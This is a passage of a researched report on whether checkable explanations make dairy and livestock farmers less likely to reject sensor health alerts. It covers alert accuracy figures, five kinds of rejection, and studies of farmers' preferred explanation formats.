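# Whether checkable explanations make farmers less likely to reject automated livestock alerts

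## Sensor alerts on livestock farms and what it means to reject one

Precision livestock farming uses sensors and software to monitor farm animals continuously, and usually individually. It is most developed in dairy herds, where each animal is valuable and sensors can measure milk every day, but researchers have tried similar systems on beef cattle and sheep. A device on the neck, leg or ear, or in the stomach, records movement, chewing or temperature. Software uses this record to produce an *alert*, a message that an animal is probably ill, lame, in heat or otherwise in need of attention. More than 60 wearable products are on the market, according to *Biosensors in precision livestock farming in dairy production* (Lee, Tedeschi and Seo, 2026).

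Farmers do not act on many of these alerts. *Rejection* means not acting on an alert, whether from disbelief, lack of time, lack of a useful response or inattention. A common proposal is to attach reasons to each alert, on the theory that farmers will be more likely to act if they can see why the system flagged a cow and check those reasons. Judging that theory requires knowing how the system produces alerts and how often they are right.

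### From a sensor reading to a treated cow

An *automatic milking system* is a robot that milks cows without a person present and lists the cows whose readings look abnormal. In an ordinary parlour, the milker draws the first squirts of milk by hand and looks for flakes, clots, pus or watery milk, which are signs of *mastitis*, inflammation of the udder. Veterinarians call mastitis *clinical* when the milk or udder is visibly abnormal and *subclinical* when it is not. European law requires producers to assess the milk at every milking, so a robot needs another way to check it.

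The usual substitute is electrical conductivity. Infection makes the udder's blood vessels leaky and damages the cells' ion pumps, which changes the mix of salts in the milk and therefore its conductivity (Hogeveen, Kamphuis and colleagues, *Sensors and Clinical Mastitis*, 2010). Milk temperature and fat content also affect conductivity, so a high reading is a reason to look at the cow but is far from a diagnosis.

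A *classifier* is a model that turns such readings into a category or a risk score. Robots made by the Swedish manufacturer DeLaval measure conductivity and traces of blood in each quarter of the udder, and combine these with the time since the last milking into a mastitis detection index between 1 and 6. *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis* (Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeLaval advises farmers to check a cow at 1.4 or above and treats 2.0 or above as an acute warning. The index is the score, and 1.4 is the *threshold*, the value at which a score becomes an alert. Some manufacturers use a plain rule instead of a score. For example, one list on robots from the German firm GEA shows every cow whose highest and lowest quarters differ in conductivity by at least 30% over the last four milkings.

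Wearable devices work in much the same way. *Association between Rumination Times Detected by an Ear Tag-Based Accelerometer System* describes a tag that records the movement of a cow's head and ears once a second and sends the data to a server on the farm. A machine-learning program compares the cow's rumination (cud chewing) with the previous hours every 20 minutes, and with the past day and past few days every hour. A steep fall triggers a health alert on a computer and a mobile device. Collars are suited to tracking eating and rumination, while leg bands are better for gait. According to Lee and colleagues, the hardware often fails: ear tags fall out, manure covers leg bands, and signals from inside the body drop out, leaving gaps in the data the classifier uses.

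Farmers receive an alert as a notification or a line on a list. None of the four robot manufacturers in the Bavarian study supplied a definition of clinical mastitis, and their lists don't name it, indicating only a possible udder problem. Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on dairy farmers' management practices*, asked 47 farmers from the same group of herds how they followed up alerts. Reading the lists took a median of five minutes a day, and four in five farmers did it almost entirely alone. In the barn, most felt the udder and looked at the first milk. Many also used the California Mastitis Test, a quick test that forms a gel in milk with a high *somatic cell count* (the concentration of body cells, which white blood cells raise during an infection). Hogeveen and colleagues pointed out that this check takes more work with a robot than in a parlour, because someone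 has to find the cow, fetch her and examine her in the barn.

Accepting a false alert can lead to unnecessary treatment as well as an unnecessary check. *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System* (Pries, Nankemann and colleagues, 2026) followed 102 mastitis alerts on nine German dairy farms. The alerts came from a system made by the Austrian company smaXtec. It uses a bolus, a capsule that stays in the cow's forestomach and measures temperature and movement, and software that looks for departures from each cow's normal temperature. After each alert, farm staff examined the cow and took milk samples, and the researchers asked about the cow again four days later. Forty cows had clinical mastitis on the day of sampling or developed it within those four days. The farms treated all forty, 34 of them with both antibiotics and an anti-inflammatory drug. They also treated 39 of the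 62 cows that never showed clinical mastitis, mostly with an anti-inflammatory alone, but seven of these cows received antibiotics. In some of the seven, the drug may have stopped a real infection before it became visible.

### How often an alert is right

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system flags. *Specificity* is the share of healthy animals that it leaves unflagged. A farmer looking at a list wants to know something else, namely whether this particular cow is ill, and the measure for that is the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are true cases. It depends on sensitivity and specificity and also on prevalence, the share of animals that have the condition:

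positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Between September 2019 and August 2020, technicians in the Bavarian study visited 114 farms with milking robots, examined the lactating cows by hand and compared their findings with the robots' own lists. The DeLaval herds included 1,831 cows, of which 70 had clinical mastitis. At the threshold of 1.4, the index had a sensitivity of 61.4% and a specificity of 89.3%, so it flagged 43 of the 70 sick cows and raised about 188 false alerts among the other 1,761. Of the roughly 231 alerts, 43 were correct, a positive predictive value of about 19%. A farmer checking every cow on the list would have found normal-looking milk about four times out of five.

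Even with a specificity of 89.3%, false alerts outnumbered true ones, because there were 25 cows without clinical mastitis for every cow with it. A modest error rate in the larger group therefore produced more alerts than the correct detections in the smaller one.

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but leaves more sick cows undetected. With the cut-off at 2.0, sensitivity fell to 31.4% and specificity rose to 97.2%. The list shrinks from 231 cows to about 71, which saves the farmer about 160 trips, and the positive predictive value rises to 31%. But the index now misses 48 of the 70 sick cows, 21 more than before. Every threshold involves this trade-off, and the right one depends on the farm. *Near Real-Time Calving Detection in Grazing Cows Using GNSS-Derived Behavioral Anomalies*, a study of satellite-tracking collars, suggests that remote or short-handed farms may prefer strict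 thresholds and fewer alerts, whereas closely supervised herds can use lower ones.

Robots from the other manufacturers did no better. The counts below follow from the percentages that Bausewein and colleagues published.

| Warning list | Cows (clinical cases) | Cases flagged | Cases missed | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLaval, index 1.4 or above | 1,831 (70) | 43 | 27 | 188 | 19% |
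| DeLaval, index 2.0 or above | 1,831 (70) | 22 | 48 | 49 | 31% |
| GEA, difference between quarters | 1,616 (54) | 41 | 13 | 325 | 11% |
| Lely, monitor list | 2,076 (78) | 61 | 17 | 276 | 18% |
| Lemmer-Fullwood, conductivity alert | 1,545 (37) | 25 | 12 | 118 | 17% |

In 2010, Hogeveen and colleagues called for a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 99%. No list in the table reaches that specificity. In the DeLaval herds, a system that met both thresholds would have flagged 56 sick cows and about 18 others, so about three in four alerts would have been correct.

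Even with a good system, a smaller share of alerts is correct when fewer animals are ill. Lee and colleagues give the example of a herd of 100 animals in which 20 are ill. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, 18 of 22 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of 82%. In herds where 3.8% of cows are ill, as in the DeLaval group, the same system's value would drop to about 42%. The share also depends on whether the system judges each animal or each milking. Hogeveen and colleagues put clinical mastitis at roughly four cases per 10,000 milkings. A detector that met their requirements and judged each milking separately would raise about three correct alerts and a hundred false ones per 10,000 milkings.

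Many of the false alerts in Bavaria may, however, have been subclinical mastitis. The technicians counted only visible disease, while the sensors respond to changes in the milk that no one can see. Cows with a raised cell count at both of their last two monthly milk tests were more likely to appear on the robots' lists without clinical mastitis, and cows with two low counts had up to five times the odds of staying off the lists. A farmer who checked a cow with subclinical mastitis would still have seen no signs of disease.

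*Application of precision livestock farming*, a systematic review by Sani, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), covers 151 sensor systems for dairy cows in articles from 2014 to 2024.

| Condition | Systems | Reported sensitivity | Reported specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastitis | 52 | 26–98% | 40–99.8% |
| Fertility, mostly heat detection | 50 | 45–98% | 70–99% |
| Lameness and other locomotion problems | 35 | 58–97% | 42–99% |
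| Metabolic disorders | 14 | 57–93% | 47%, from the one study that gave both measures |

The highest sensitivities and specificities in these ranges come from different systems. The mastitis model with a specificity of 99.8% caught only 38% to 53% of cases, and the best combination was a sensitivity of 82–95% with a specificity of 93–95%. Sani and colleagues found that newer algorithms had not improved detection very much, and they wonder whether biological variation between animals limits how well any algorithm can do. They also sorted the 151 systems by what they do with a detection, and found that none recommended or carried out an action. They acknowledge that commercial products may be ahead of the published literature here.

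In a more recent field study of alerts from a commercial bolus, Pries and colleagues planned for a positive predictive value of 80% but measured 39.2% (40 of 102 alerts). The figure ranged from 0% to 100% on individual farms, although no farm contributed more than 23 alerts. The overall figure is twice the DeLaval figure from Bavaria, but the two are not directly comparable because the Bavarian technicians judged each cow on a single visit, while bolus alerts could be confirmed over four days. The bolus study also gives no sensitivity because nobody examined the unflagged cows. *Using precision tools to manage and evaluate the effects*, a small trial with beef cattle, shows both false alarms and missed cases in one herd. The system produced 146 health alerts for 34 of 60 heifers. Three of those 34 needed treatment, and staff found foot rot in nine other heifers for which the system had raised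 no alert.

### Five kinds of rejection

An alert that nobody acted on looks the same in a system's log whatever the cause. The cause matters because explanations can address only some of them. Roelofs and van Knegsel (2026), in *Ethical and practical trade-offs in AI- and sensor-based disease detection*, note that researchers have measured technical performance well but know much less about how it translates into farmers' decisions. This section provisionally divides the causes into five.

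The most obvious kind of rejection is *disbelief*, where the farmer reads the alert, judges it false and doesn't check the animal. In the Bavarian survey by Bausewein and colleagues, 57% of farmers agreed that they no longer checked "chronic" cows, those that set off alerts repeatedly without visible signs of mastitis. These farmers doubt alerts about a particular cow because of their experience with her. An explanation has the most potential to change the farmer's decision here, because it could show how today's alert differs from last week's, such as a different udder quarter or a fever on top of the usual high conductivity. It could equally well confirm the doubt, which would be good if the alert is false.

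Sometimes a farmer thinks an alert may well be right but still does not check the cow, which is called *belief without inspection*. There may be no one free to fetch the cow, or the farmer may expect that a mild case would go untreated anyway. The same survey found that 42% of farmers went to look only after four or more warnings in a row. Some of them doubt the first warning and others are rationing their time, but the survey answers cannot separate the two groups. Either way, they are in effect raising the alert threshold and accepting that they will miss some mild cases. An explanation that conveyed urgency might change the order in which a farmer visits cows, but it would not give the farmer more time or provide a treatment where none exists.

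*Ignoring without any judgement* means the farmer never opens the list, or dismisses the notification along with a dozen others. Lee and colleagues name alert fatigue, in which too many messages dull attention, among the barriers to using sensors on farms. Reasons attached to an unread alert have no effect, and longer messages might make the problem worse.

A farmer who goes to the cow, finds nothing and does nothing is *overruling after inspection*. A careful user should do this with most false alerts, so it shouldn't be counted as a failure of trust. But it can still be a mistake. In the bolus study, 81 of the 102 cows showed no clinical mastitis on the day of sampling, and 19 of those 81 developed it within the next four days. An explanation could help in such cases. From it, the farmer could learn which quarter to examine, or that a temperature rise may come days before any visible sign,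 so the cow should be checked again the next day.

The last kind is *abandoning the system*, where the farmer switches off the notifications or leaves the collars in a drawer. Farmers do this in response to a long run of alerts, so a better explanation for any one alert probably comes too late, though good explanations from the start might keep them patient for longer.

The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Accepting wrong outputs is *over-reliance*. An explanation that made farmers accept every alert would eliminate rejections but produce a great deal of over-reliance. For example, a farmer who treated every cow on the DeLaval list would have treated 188 cows without clinical mastitis in order to reach 43 that had it.

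### What an explanation is, and what a farmer can check

An *explanation* is information given with an output about why the system produced it. *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (2025) uses four forms of explanation for a hypothetical dairy herd program: a sentence about a cow's health, rules that check each of her readings against a healthy range, a comparison with other cows in the herd, and a chart of her readings over time.

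Computer scientists often use "explanation" in a narrower sense, to mean an *attribution*, which assigns each input a share of the credit for an output. The best-known kind uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier estimates a cow's risk of mastitis at 5% with no data about her, 35% with only her conductivity, 15% with only her milk yield, and 65% with both. Conductivity adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its share is 40 points. Milk yield adds 10 or 30, so its share is 20. The shares add up to the full rise from 5% to 65%. *An Explainable AI based approach for Monitoring Animal Health* (2025) applies a method of this family to a classifier of animal sensor data,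 using 100 readings, 25 drawn at random from each category.

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what determined the model's output, and *plausible* if it looks right to a person. It can easily be one without the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes this point about language models, whose explanations can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that produced the answer. Researchers cannot read reasons directly from those computations, so they test faithfulness indirectly, using tests that rest on different assumptions.

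An explanation is *checkable* if the user can test its claims against the animal, the records or the raw data. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes a similar argument, that explanations improve joint decisions by people and AI to the extent that they let the person verify the recommendation. Its main example is a maze, where finding the way through takes time but anyone can see whether a path drawn by the computer crosses a wall. Attributions usually can't be checked this way. A farmer can confirm that a cow's conductivity is high, but examining the cow can't show whether the reading contributed 40 points to her score, because that is a claim about the software.

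A farmer can often check whether an explanation is true of the cow, but rarely whether it is the reason the model raised the alert. Suppose a phone shows an alert with the reason "rumination down by a third". The farmer watches the cow, sees that she is hardly chewing, and calls the veterinarian. The explanation was true and useful, but the classifier may have responded to her temperature, and the line about rumination may have been a plausible addition. The farmer cannot find out, and often neither can anyone else outside the company. Pries and colleagues had no access to the structure, thresholds, weights or training data behind the bolus alerts, so they could not say why the system had flagged cows that stayed free of clinical mastitis. The exact workings of the ear-tag algorithm are likewise its maker's intellectual property.

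There are exceptions. A fixed rule such as GEA's 30% difference between quarters is its own explanation, and a farmer who has the readings can redo the calculation. GEA's list still had the lowest positive predictive value of the five in the table. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a more ambitious attempt, a classifier of pain in sheep. The classifier's final step uses only scores for named facial signs, such as ear position or tightening around the eye, so an explanation that lists those scores is faithful to that step by construction. For one sheep in moderate pain, the system scored the eyes as wide open and the ears and muzzle as relaxed, and concluded with 37% confidence that the animal was in no pain. The explanation agreed with the prediction, and both were wrong. Because each item on the list described something visible, a shepherd might have caught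 the error by comparing the list with the sheep's face. The shepherd could not have learned from the face why the image software scored the eyes as open.

A farmer deciding what to do about one cow may only need to check the alert against the cow. That check is less useful for predicting when the system will next be wrong, because its errors depend on what the model responds to.

There are four views about rejected alerts. The first is that farmers reject alerts because they cannot see the reasons for them, so showing the reasons would help. The second is that the alerts themselves are the problem, because too many are false or lead to nothing a farmer can use. The third is that farmers judge a system by who vouches for it and how it has performed, and care little about its reasoning. The fourth is that persuasive explanations can make experts accept wrong outputs, so a fall in rejections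 might be harmful.

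## The view that farmers reject alerts because they cannot see the reasons

On this view, a farmer who ignores an unexplained alert is behaving sensibly. Mengisti Berihu Girmay, a computer scientist at the University of Kaiserslautern-Landau in Germany, has argued this about dairy farming in a series of papers. In *The role of explainability in AI for agriculture*, Girmay gives the example of a monitoring system that recommends a change of feed. If the recommendation goes against the farmer's own judgement and isn't explained, "farmers might well favor their experience and intuition over AI-generated recommendations". In *Explainability Needs in Agriculture*, Girmay, Droste and colleagues (2025) write that farmers may reject advice they can't understand, "given that their livelihood depends on their decisions".

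Farmers can have considerable experience of their own to weigh against an alert. Swedish farmers call it *djuröga*, an eye for animals, according to *Social and ethical implications of data and technology use on farms*, a study based partly on focus groups with dairy farmers. "You know more about your animals when you see them every day", one of them said. Another described seeing a disease coming a day ahead, in a calf that was drinking only a little.

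The argument is most persuasive when the farmer and the system disagree. If a cow looks well at morning milking and sets off a mastitis alert an hour later, the system may be responding to her milk's usual high conductivity or to a fever that began overnight. Without reasons, the two alerts look identical, and a farmer who has had many of the first kind will probably ignore both.

*Exploring explanation deficits in subclinical mastitis detection with explainable boosting machines* also states that farmers are more likely to use a prediction tool if they can easily understand how it works and why it made a given prediction. It recommends a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that a person can inspect each contribution. Bhattarai, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Scale, trust, and the digital divide*, reviewed 38 studies of AI in all kinds of farming and concluded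 that trust was consistently lower when farmers could not easily understand how a system had reached its prediction, or why the prediction differed from what they expected.

### The argument step by step

The argument has five steps, and they differ in how much evidence supports them.

1. Farmers bear the cost of a wrong decision about an animal. *Measured, in general terms.*
2. They can't see why the system raised an alert. *Documented for some products.*
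3. When an unexplained alert conflicts with their own judgement, they follow their own judgement. *Mostly assumed.*
4. If they saw the reasons, they would understand the alert better and trust the system more. *Measured only through ratings of imaginary systems.*
5. Farmers who trusted the system more would act on more of its alerts. *Assumed.*

Of the 40 German farmers whom Girmay and colleagues surveyed, 37 said that dairy farming was their main source of income, so the first step holds as a general claim. But acting on a single health alert usually takes no more than a walk to the cow and a look at her milk. Girmay's examples, feeding and irrigation, involve larger commitments. A farmer has more reason to want an explanation before changing a whole herd's ration than before checking one udder.

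The second step holds for smaXtec's mastitis alerts, whose workings are secret, but not for alerts based on a fixed rule, such as GEA's.

The evidence for the third step comes mainly from farming in general. Some of the studies that Bhattarai and colleagues reviewed found that farmers trust their peers, agronomists and public farm advisers far more than the output of an algorithm. The reviewers attribute this to advisers being able to justify their reasoning and answer follow-up questions. But farmers also know their advisers and have seen how their past advice turned out, and these findings don't show how much of the trust comes from the reasons and how much from that familiarity.

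According to the Swedish study, farmers cannot always put the signs of illness fully into words either. A farmer who isolates a calf because something about it seems wrong acts without stating reasons, and presumably trusts that feeling because it has been right before. If so, farmers may trust their own judgement over the alert because of that record, and adding reasons to the alert would not make them trust it as much.

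A study described in the review *Precision Livestock Farming* provides some evidence against the fifth step. The dairy farmers in the study generally believed health alarms were true but did not always examine the cow.

Even if all five steps hold, opacity might explain only a small part of farmers' distrust. Bhattarai and colleagues sorted the obstacles reported in the 38 studies they reviewed into five groups. Data governance, meaning who owns, sees and profits from a farm's data, came up in 21 studies, and lack of technical skills in 12. Lack of explainability came up in 10, as did unreliable output and high cost. Their search terms included "explainable" and "interpretable", which should have favoured studies concerned with explanation, so 10 out of 38 is low. However, a count of papers does not measure how many farmers have the problem or how much it affects what they do.

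*Building Trust in AI Farming Tools* (Joosse, 2024) reports a similar result from a survey of 312 maize and soybean farmers in South Dakota. The largest group, 70% of the farmers, worried mostly about data security, knowledge and cost, and only somewhat about whether they could be confident in a system's recommendations. Another 22% were highly concerned about all four. "Knowledge" included how the tools work and how to interpret their output, so some of that concern may reflect a demand for explanations. The survey also covered crop farmers' decisions about adopting a system, which may differ from a livestock farmer's decision about whether to check a cow after an alert.

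### Four ways to explain a mastitis warning

Girmay, Felix Möhrle and Jens Henningsen studied the fourth step directly, using a made-up herd management program that warned of mastitis. Their first study, *Exploring explainability formats to aid decision-making in dairy farming systems* (2024), asked German dairy farmers to rate four formats for explaining the warning: a short text, a checklist of rules, a herd comparison and a time series (a chart of the cow's readings over time). They scored each format from 1 to 5 for how easy it was to understand and for how much they would trust a system that used it. Of the 23 farmers who took part, 14 completed the survey.

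Girmay and Möhrle then showed the same formats to people who work for dairy software companies and asked them to predict how farmers would respond to each one. Thirteen of the 25 participants finished. *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* compares the two groups. The table gives median ratings, and the last column shows how many providers chose each format as the best for farmers.

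| Format | Comprehensibility: farmers | Comprehensibility: providers' guess | Trust: farmers | Trust: providers' guess | Providers' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Rules | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Herd comparison | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Time series | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |

The providers preferred rules. Two said rules were the easiest format to implement, which benefits the software company, and the clearest to communicate. Girmay and Möhrle suspect that people who work with code find rules especially intuitive. Providers who chose the text format thought that farmers have little time and want as few numbers and charts as possible, but one farmer complained that the text was not detailed enough. Providers and farmers differed most over the time series, which farmers found easier to understand than the providers had expected.

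The farmers did not agree on a best format. Each drew both praise and criticism, and several farmers wanted to switch between formats depending on the situation. *Perspectives on Explanation Formats* nevertheless describes the time series as the farmers' favourite, followed by rules. Many farmers said the time series was best for making decisions and choosing a treatment, because how an individual animal changes matters most.

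Yet the time series also had the lowest median for trust. With 14 ratings, a median of 2.5 means that seven farmers gave it a 2 or less. Its median for comprehensibility means that seven gave it full marks on that scale. Girmay and Möhrle could not explain the discrepancy. Perhaps a chart lets farmers reach their own conclusion, so that they value it without having to trust the program's. In that case a good explanation could improve a farmer's decisions while making the farmer less reliant on the system, which would look like a failure if judged by trust ratings. The discrepancy may also be noise, since one different answer in a group this small could have shifted the median by half a point.

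Whatever the reason, the result fits poorly with the fourth step, which predicts that understanding and trust will rise together. A more basic problem with using these studies to support that step is that the farmers rated four explained warnings and no unexplained one. The ratings can therefore show which format they trusted more, but not whether any of the four raised their trust.

### How much detail farmers want

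Girmay and colleagues next asked farmers how much explanation they wanted. Between December 2024 and February 2025, 57 German dairy farmers took part in an online survey, and 40 completed it. Eight of the 40 also gave 10- to 25-minute interviews. The 40 were between 22 and 67 years old, and most kept between 31 and 150 cows. They read three imaginary outputs: advice to give the herd 10% more protein and 5% less fibre, an alert that a cow was in heat, and a warning that a cow probably had mastitis. For each output, they chose one of five explanations with different amounts of detail. They also chose how much they wanted to know about what the company did with their data.

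Girmay's 2026 slides, *User-Centered Explainable AI for Decision Support Systems in Dairy Farming*, show the five options for the heat alert. The barest stated only that the cow was in heat, and the next added that her movement suggested it. A fuller one mentioned increased walking over the last 24 hours, and another added that this indicated restlessness and matched known patterns for heat. The most detailed stated that her movement had "increased by 40% compared to normally observed values" and that she was spending less time lying down.

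More detail did not always make these explanations easier to check. A farmer cannot test the claim that a cow's walking matches known patterns, but can compare the 40% figure with the activity record and watch the cow to see whether she lies down.

The researchers then used clustering to sort people who gave similar answers into five groups, and created a fictional farmer to represent each group.

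| User type | Share (farmers) | Reasons for the system's output | Information about data use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefree power-user | 12.5% (5) | Detailed | Little |
| Detail-oriented privacy-skeptic | 25% (10) | Detailed | Full |
| Minimalist | 17.5% (7) | Little | Little |
| Pragmatist | 20% (8) | Enough to act on | Basic |
| Selective privacy-skeptic | 25% (10) | Moderate for breeding and health, none for feeding | Full |

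This view fits 15 of the 40 farmers well, the power-users and the detail-oriented skeptics. The skeptics want explanations they can check: "I want to understand why and be able to verify it". (The researchers compiled the quotations from the interviews to illustrate each type, so they are not necessarily any one farmer's words.) The view fits the seven minimalists badly. They want to know when an animal is ill or in heat, but want systems to "explain things only when I ask", so a paragraph of reasons under every alert would annoy them.

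The selective privacy-skeptic, a fictional farmer representing a quarter of the sample, is a harder case for the argument. He is 62, has 20 years of experience, and wants reasons for advice on breeding and health, where he feels less sure of himself. On feeding, where he is confident, he relies on his own judgement and wants no explanation. This group reported roughly the reverse of Girmay's account, in which reasons should matter most where an output has to compete with long experience. A farmer who is sure he can recognise a sick cow might then dismiss a well-explained alert as readily as an unexplained one.

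Girmay and colleagues also tested whether these preferences were linked to characteristics such as age, education and use of technology, but their paper contradicts itself about age. They write, in both the text and the later slides, that older farmers wanted more detailed explanations about feeding. Their table gives a correlation of −0.340, which means that older farmers wanted less detail. The table is probably right, because they interpret another negative correlation in it, between confidence with digital systems and detail on feeding, as a wish for less detail, and because the oldest of the five types wants no explanation of feeding advice. The raw answers are confidential, so outsiders can't confirm this.

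The researchers compared eight characteristics with six preferences and found seven statistically significant links. None concerned the reasons for a heat alert or a mastitis warning. In 48 comparisons, chance alone would be expected to produce two or three such links.

### Stated preferences and real alerts

The main objection to these studies is that no participant accepted or rejected a real alert. The program and the cows were imaginary, so the warnings were neither right nor wrong. The ratings therefore can't show whether an explanation would have led a farmer to check a cow or helped the farmer tell a true alert from a false one. Girmay and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios were hypothetical and say they wrote realistic explanations to reduce the bias. That makes the answers better evidence of what farmers like to read, but they still don't show what farmers would do.

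The survey's wording is also a problem. Farmers were asked which explanation of the heat alert had "the right level of detail for you to trust the system's assessment". This wording is based on the assumption that detail produces trust, which is the point at issue. None of the five options allowed a farmer to answer that they would trust a system only after a season of correct alerts.

Reading an explanation also took the participants almost no time. The Bavarian farmers with milking robots spent a median of five minutes a day on their warning lists, and they would have to read a chart for every flagged cow in that time. The software providers who favoured short texts may be right about what farmers would read before milking, even if they misjudged what farmers prefer in a survey.

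Developers can still use the surveys to learn that a format confuses people before anyone builds it, and because farmers and providers disagree, it makes sense to ask farmers first. Testing whether reasons reduce rejection would require a different kind of study, such as one that attaches reasons to a random half of real alerts and records which cows the farmer examines. Experiments on other kinds of experts come closer to this because they measure acceptance directly.

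At least one study describes how farms use livestock alerts whose workings are secret. Pries and colleagues asked the nine German farms in their study how they used smaXtec's mastitis alerts. Eight examined the cow when they received an alert, and for seven the alerts were the main way of detecting mastitis. Because the farms did not know how the system reached its conclusions, all nine confirmed cases by at least one other method. Six used the California Mastitis Test, and others measured the acidity or conductivity of the milk.

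These farms probably viewed the product more favourably than most would. The company supplied the contact details for eight of the nine, and a farm that had given up on the alerts is unlikely to have volunteered for the extra work. Farmers also reported the alerts themselves, so some may have gone unrecorded. Still, the study shows that farmers do not necessarily reject alerts just because they cannot see the reasons for them, at least where the farm has a quick test of its own.

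### Systems that need less transparency

In *A Framework for Transparency in Precision Livestock Farming*, the philosophers Elliott and Werkheiser (2023) argue that some livestock technology can be used responsibly without much explanation. They ask developers to consider who the audience is, what it needs to know, what makes that information hard to provide, and how to get round the difficulty. They expect farmers to care less about technical detail than about what a system can do, roughly how it works and where its limits are. Farmers might also want to know the conditions under which the company tested the system, or the standard the company set. For example, a developer may be satisfied with a system that identifies 95% of injuries, when a farmer would want 99% before relying on it.

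This suggests a broader version of the argument from opacity. A farmer may reject an alert because they lack information about the system as a whole, which the reasons for a single alert do not supply. For example, a farmer who reads that a cow's temperature has risen does not learn how often such messages are false.

One strategy Elliott and Werkheiser propose is to design systems so that farmers need less transparency. They contrast *closed-loop* systems, which make adjustments on their own, with *open-loop* systems, which notify the farmer of a possible problem and leave the farmer to investigate and decide what to do. An open-loop system makes fewer decisions for the farmer, so the farmer has less need to know how it works. Elliott and Werkheiser also suggest introducing machine learning gradually and comparing its predictions with human judgement, so that users can see where the two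 differ. The conference version of their paper, *A framework for transparency in precision livestock farming*, adds that some people may not find transparency particularly helpful if they have independent reasons to trust a system.

Mastitis and heat alerts are mostly open-loop, so on this argument they are among the outputs that least need explaining. But the argument is about responsible use, and farmers might still ignore a system that they could use responsibly without explanations. Without explanations, the farmer also has to do all the checking. Most flagged cows in the Bavarian herds had no visible mastitis, so a reason that helped the farmer decide which cow to visit first would have been useful. A farmer who relied on inspection alone would also overrule early alerts like some of those on the smaXtec farms, which came before any visible sign of disease.

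## The view that farmers reject alerts because too many are false or lead to nothing

On the second view, most rejections happen because farmers don't have time to check every cow on the warning list. They skip alerts that are unlikely to identify a sick cow, or that would change nothing even if the cow were sick, and this view holds that they are usually right to do so. If that is correct, adding explanations would help less than sending fewer, more accurate alerts or giving farmers something useful to do about them.

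The choice follows a simple rule. Checking a cow is worth the trouble when

probability that she is ill × benefit of finding out now > cost of checking her

A better classifier raises the probability that an alert is correct, and a treatment that works best early raises the benefit of acting on it. Explanations mainly affect the farmer's estimate of that probability, which they can raise for one cow and lower for another. If the probability is low for nearly every cow, or the benefit is close to zero, explanations can make little difference.

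### Fifteen checks in 421 alerts

Klaske Buma, then a veterinary student, compared what farmers checked with what was wrong with their cows. She worked on seven farms with Lely milking robots around one village in the north of the Netherlands. She visited each farm five times and asked the farmer about the alerts on that day's list. Milk from all four quarters of every listed cow was then examined, including with a California Mastitis Test. Her colleague Henk Hogeveen described the results in a blog post, *Mastitis detection on farms with an AMS* (2013).

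| | Clinical mastitis | Subclinical mastitis | No mastitis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New alerts | 30 | 47 | 150 | 227 |
| Repeated alerts | 9 | 81 | 104 | 194 |
| All alerts | 39 | 128 | 254 | 421 |

The farmers had checked 15 of the 421. Ten of those were clinical mastitis, two were subclinical and three were neither. The other 29 clinical cases on the lists had so far gone unnoticed.

Dutch farming papers reported on the missed cases, which made up 74% of all clinical cases. But the farmers had also chosen well which alerts to check. Only 9% of all the alerts were clinical cases, so 15 random checks would have found one or two, while the farmers' 15 checks found ten. Among the 406 alerts they did not check, one in 14 was a clinical case. To find them all, each farmer would have had to check about 12 cows a day.

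In a questionnaire at the first visit, the farmers said they went to a cow if her milk yield had changed alarmingly, if a milking had failed, or if there were flakes or clots on the milk filter and her milk's conductivity was high. The filter strains the milk of many cows, so clots on it suggest that one of them has mastitis, and the conductivity readings help to show which. The farmers did not go if the filter was clean, the yield was normal, the cow kept reappearing on the list, or they had no time.

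Buma's counts partly support the habit of skipping cows with repeated alerts. Clinical cases made up 13% of new alerts and 5% of repeated ones. A farmer who ignored every repeated alert would have avoided 194 checks and missed nine of the 39 cases. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much harm a missed case does.

Hogeveen did not know which was true. European rules require farmers to keep visibly abnormal milk out of the tank, so the misses were bad by that standard. But many farmers who milk in a parlour find a few flakes, squirt out milk until it runs clear, and deliver the rest anyway. Whether the misses harmed the cows depends on how many recovered on their own, and on whether treatment a few days later would have worked as well. The study did not follow the cows to find out.

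Some farmers have concluded that mild cases of mastitis can be left alone, so an alert may be correct and still lead to nothing. *Dairy farmers' considerations for antimicrobial treatment of clinical mastitis in British Columbia* reports interviews with Canadian farmers. One recalled treating any cow with clots in her milk when milking in a parlour. With robots, the farmer no longer saw all the clots, but said that the cows were fine and that mastitis "does not all have to be treated". Another had watched daily cell counts climb to two million and fall back to almost nothing within days.

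De Jong, Hempenius and van der Kamp, who worked for Lely, took up Buma's result in 2014. In *How farmers make 'sense' from sensor data*, they analysed 79,230 mastitis treatments on 2,504 farms in seven countries to see what prompted farmers to treat. Farmers treated first-lactation cows sooner after an alert than older cows, and cows with very high or very low yields sooner than those in between. On the company's reading of its model, they also treated sooner if the robot had flagged the colour of the milk. De Jong and colleagues concluded that farmers "make an economic decision to treat". They inferred this motive from the pattern of treatments without asking any farmers, and their data include only cows that were eventually treated. But a farmer who waits longer over an old cow late in lactation is probably weighing what she is worth, which is different from doubting the sensor.

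### Alerts that farmers believed and left alone

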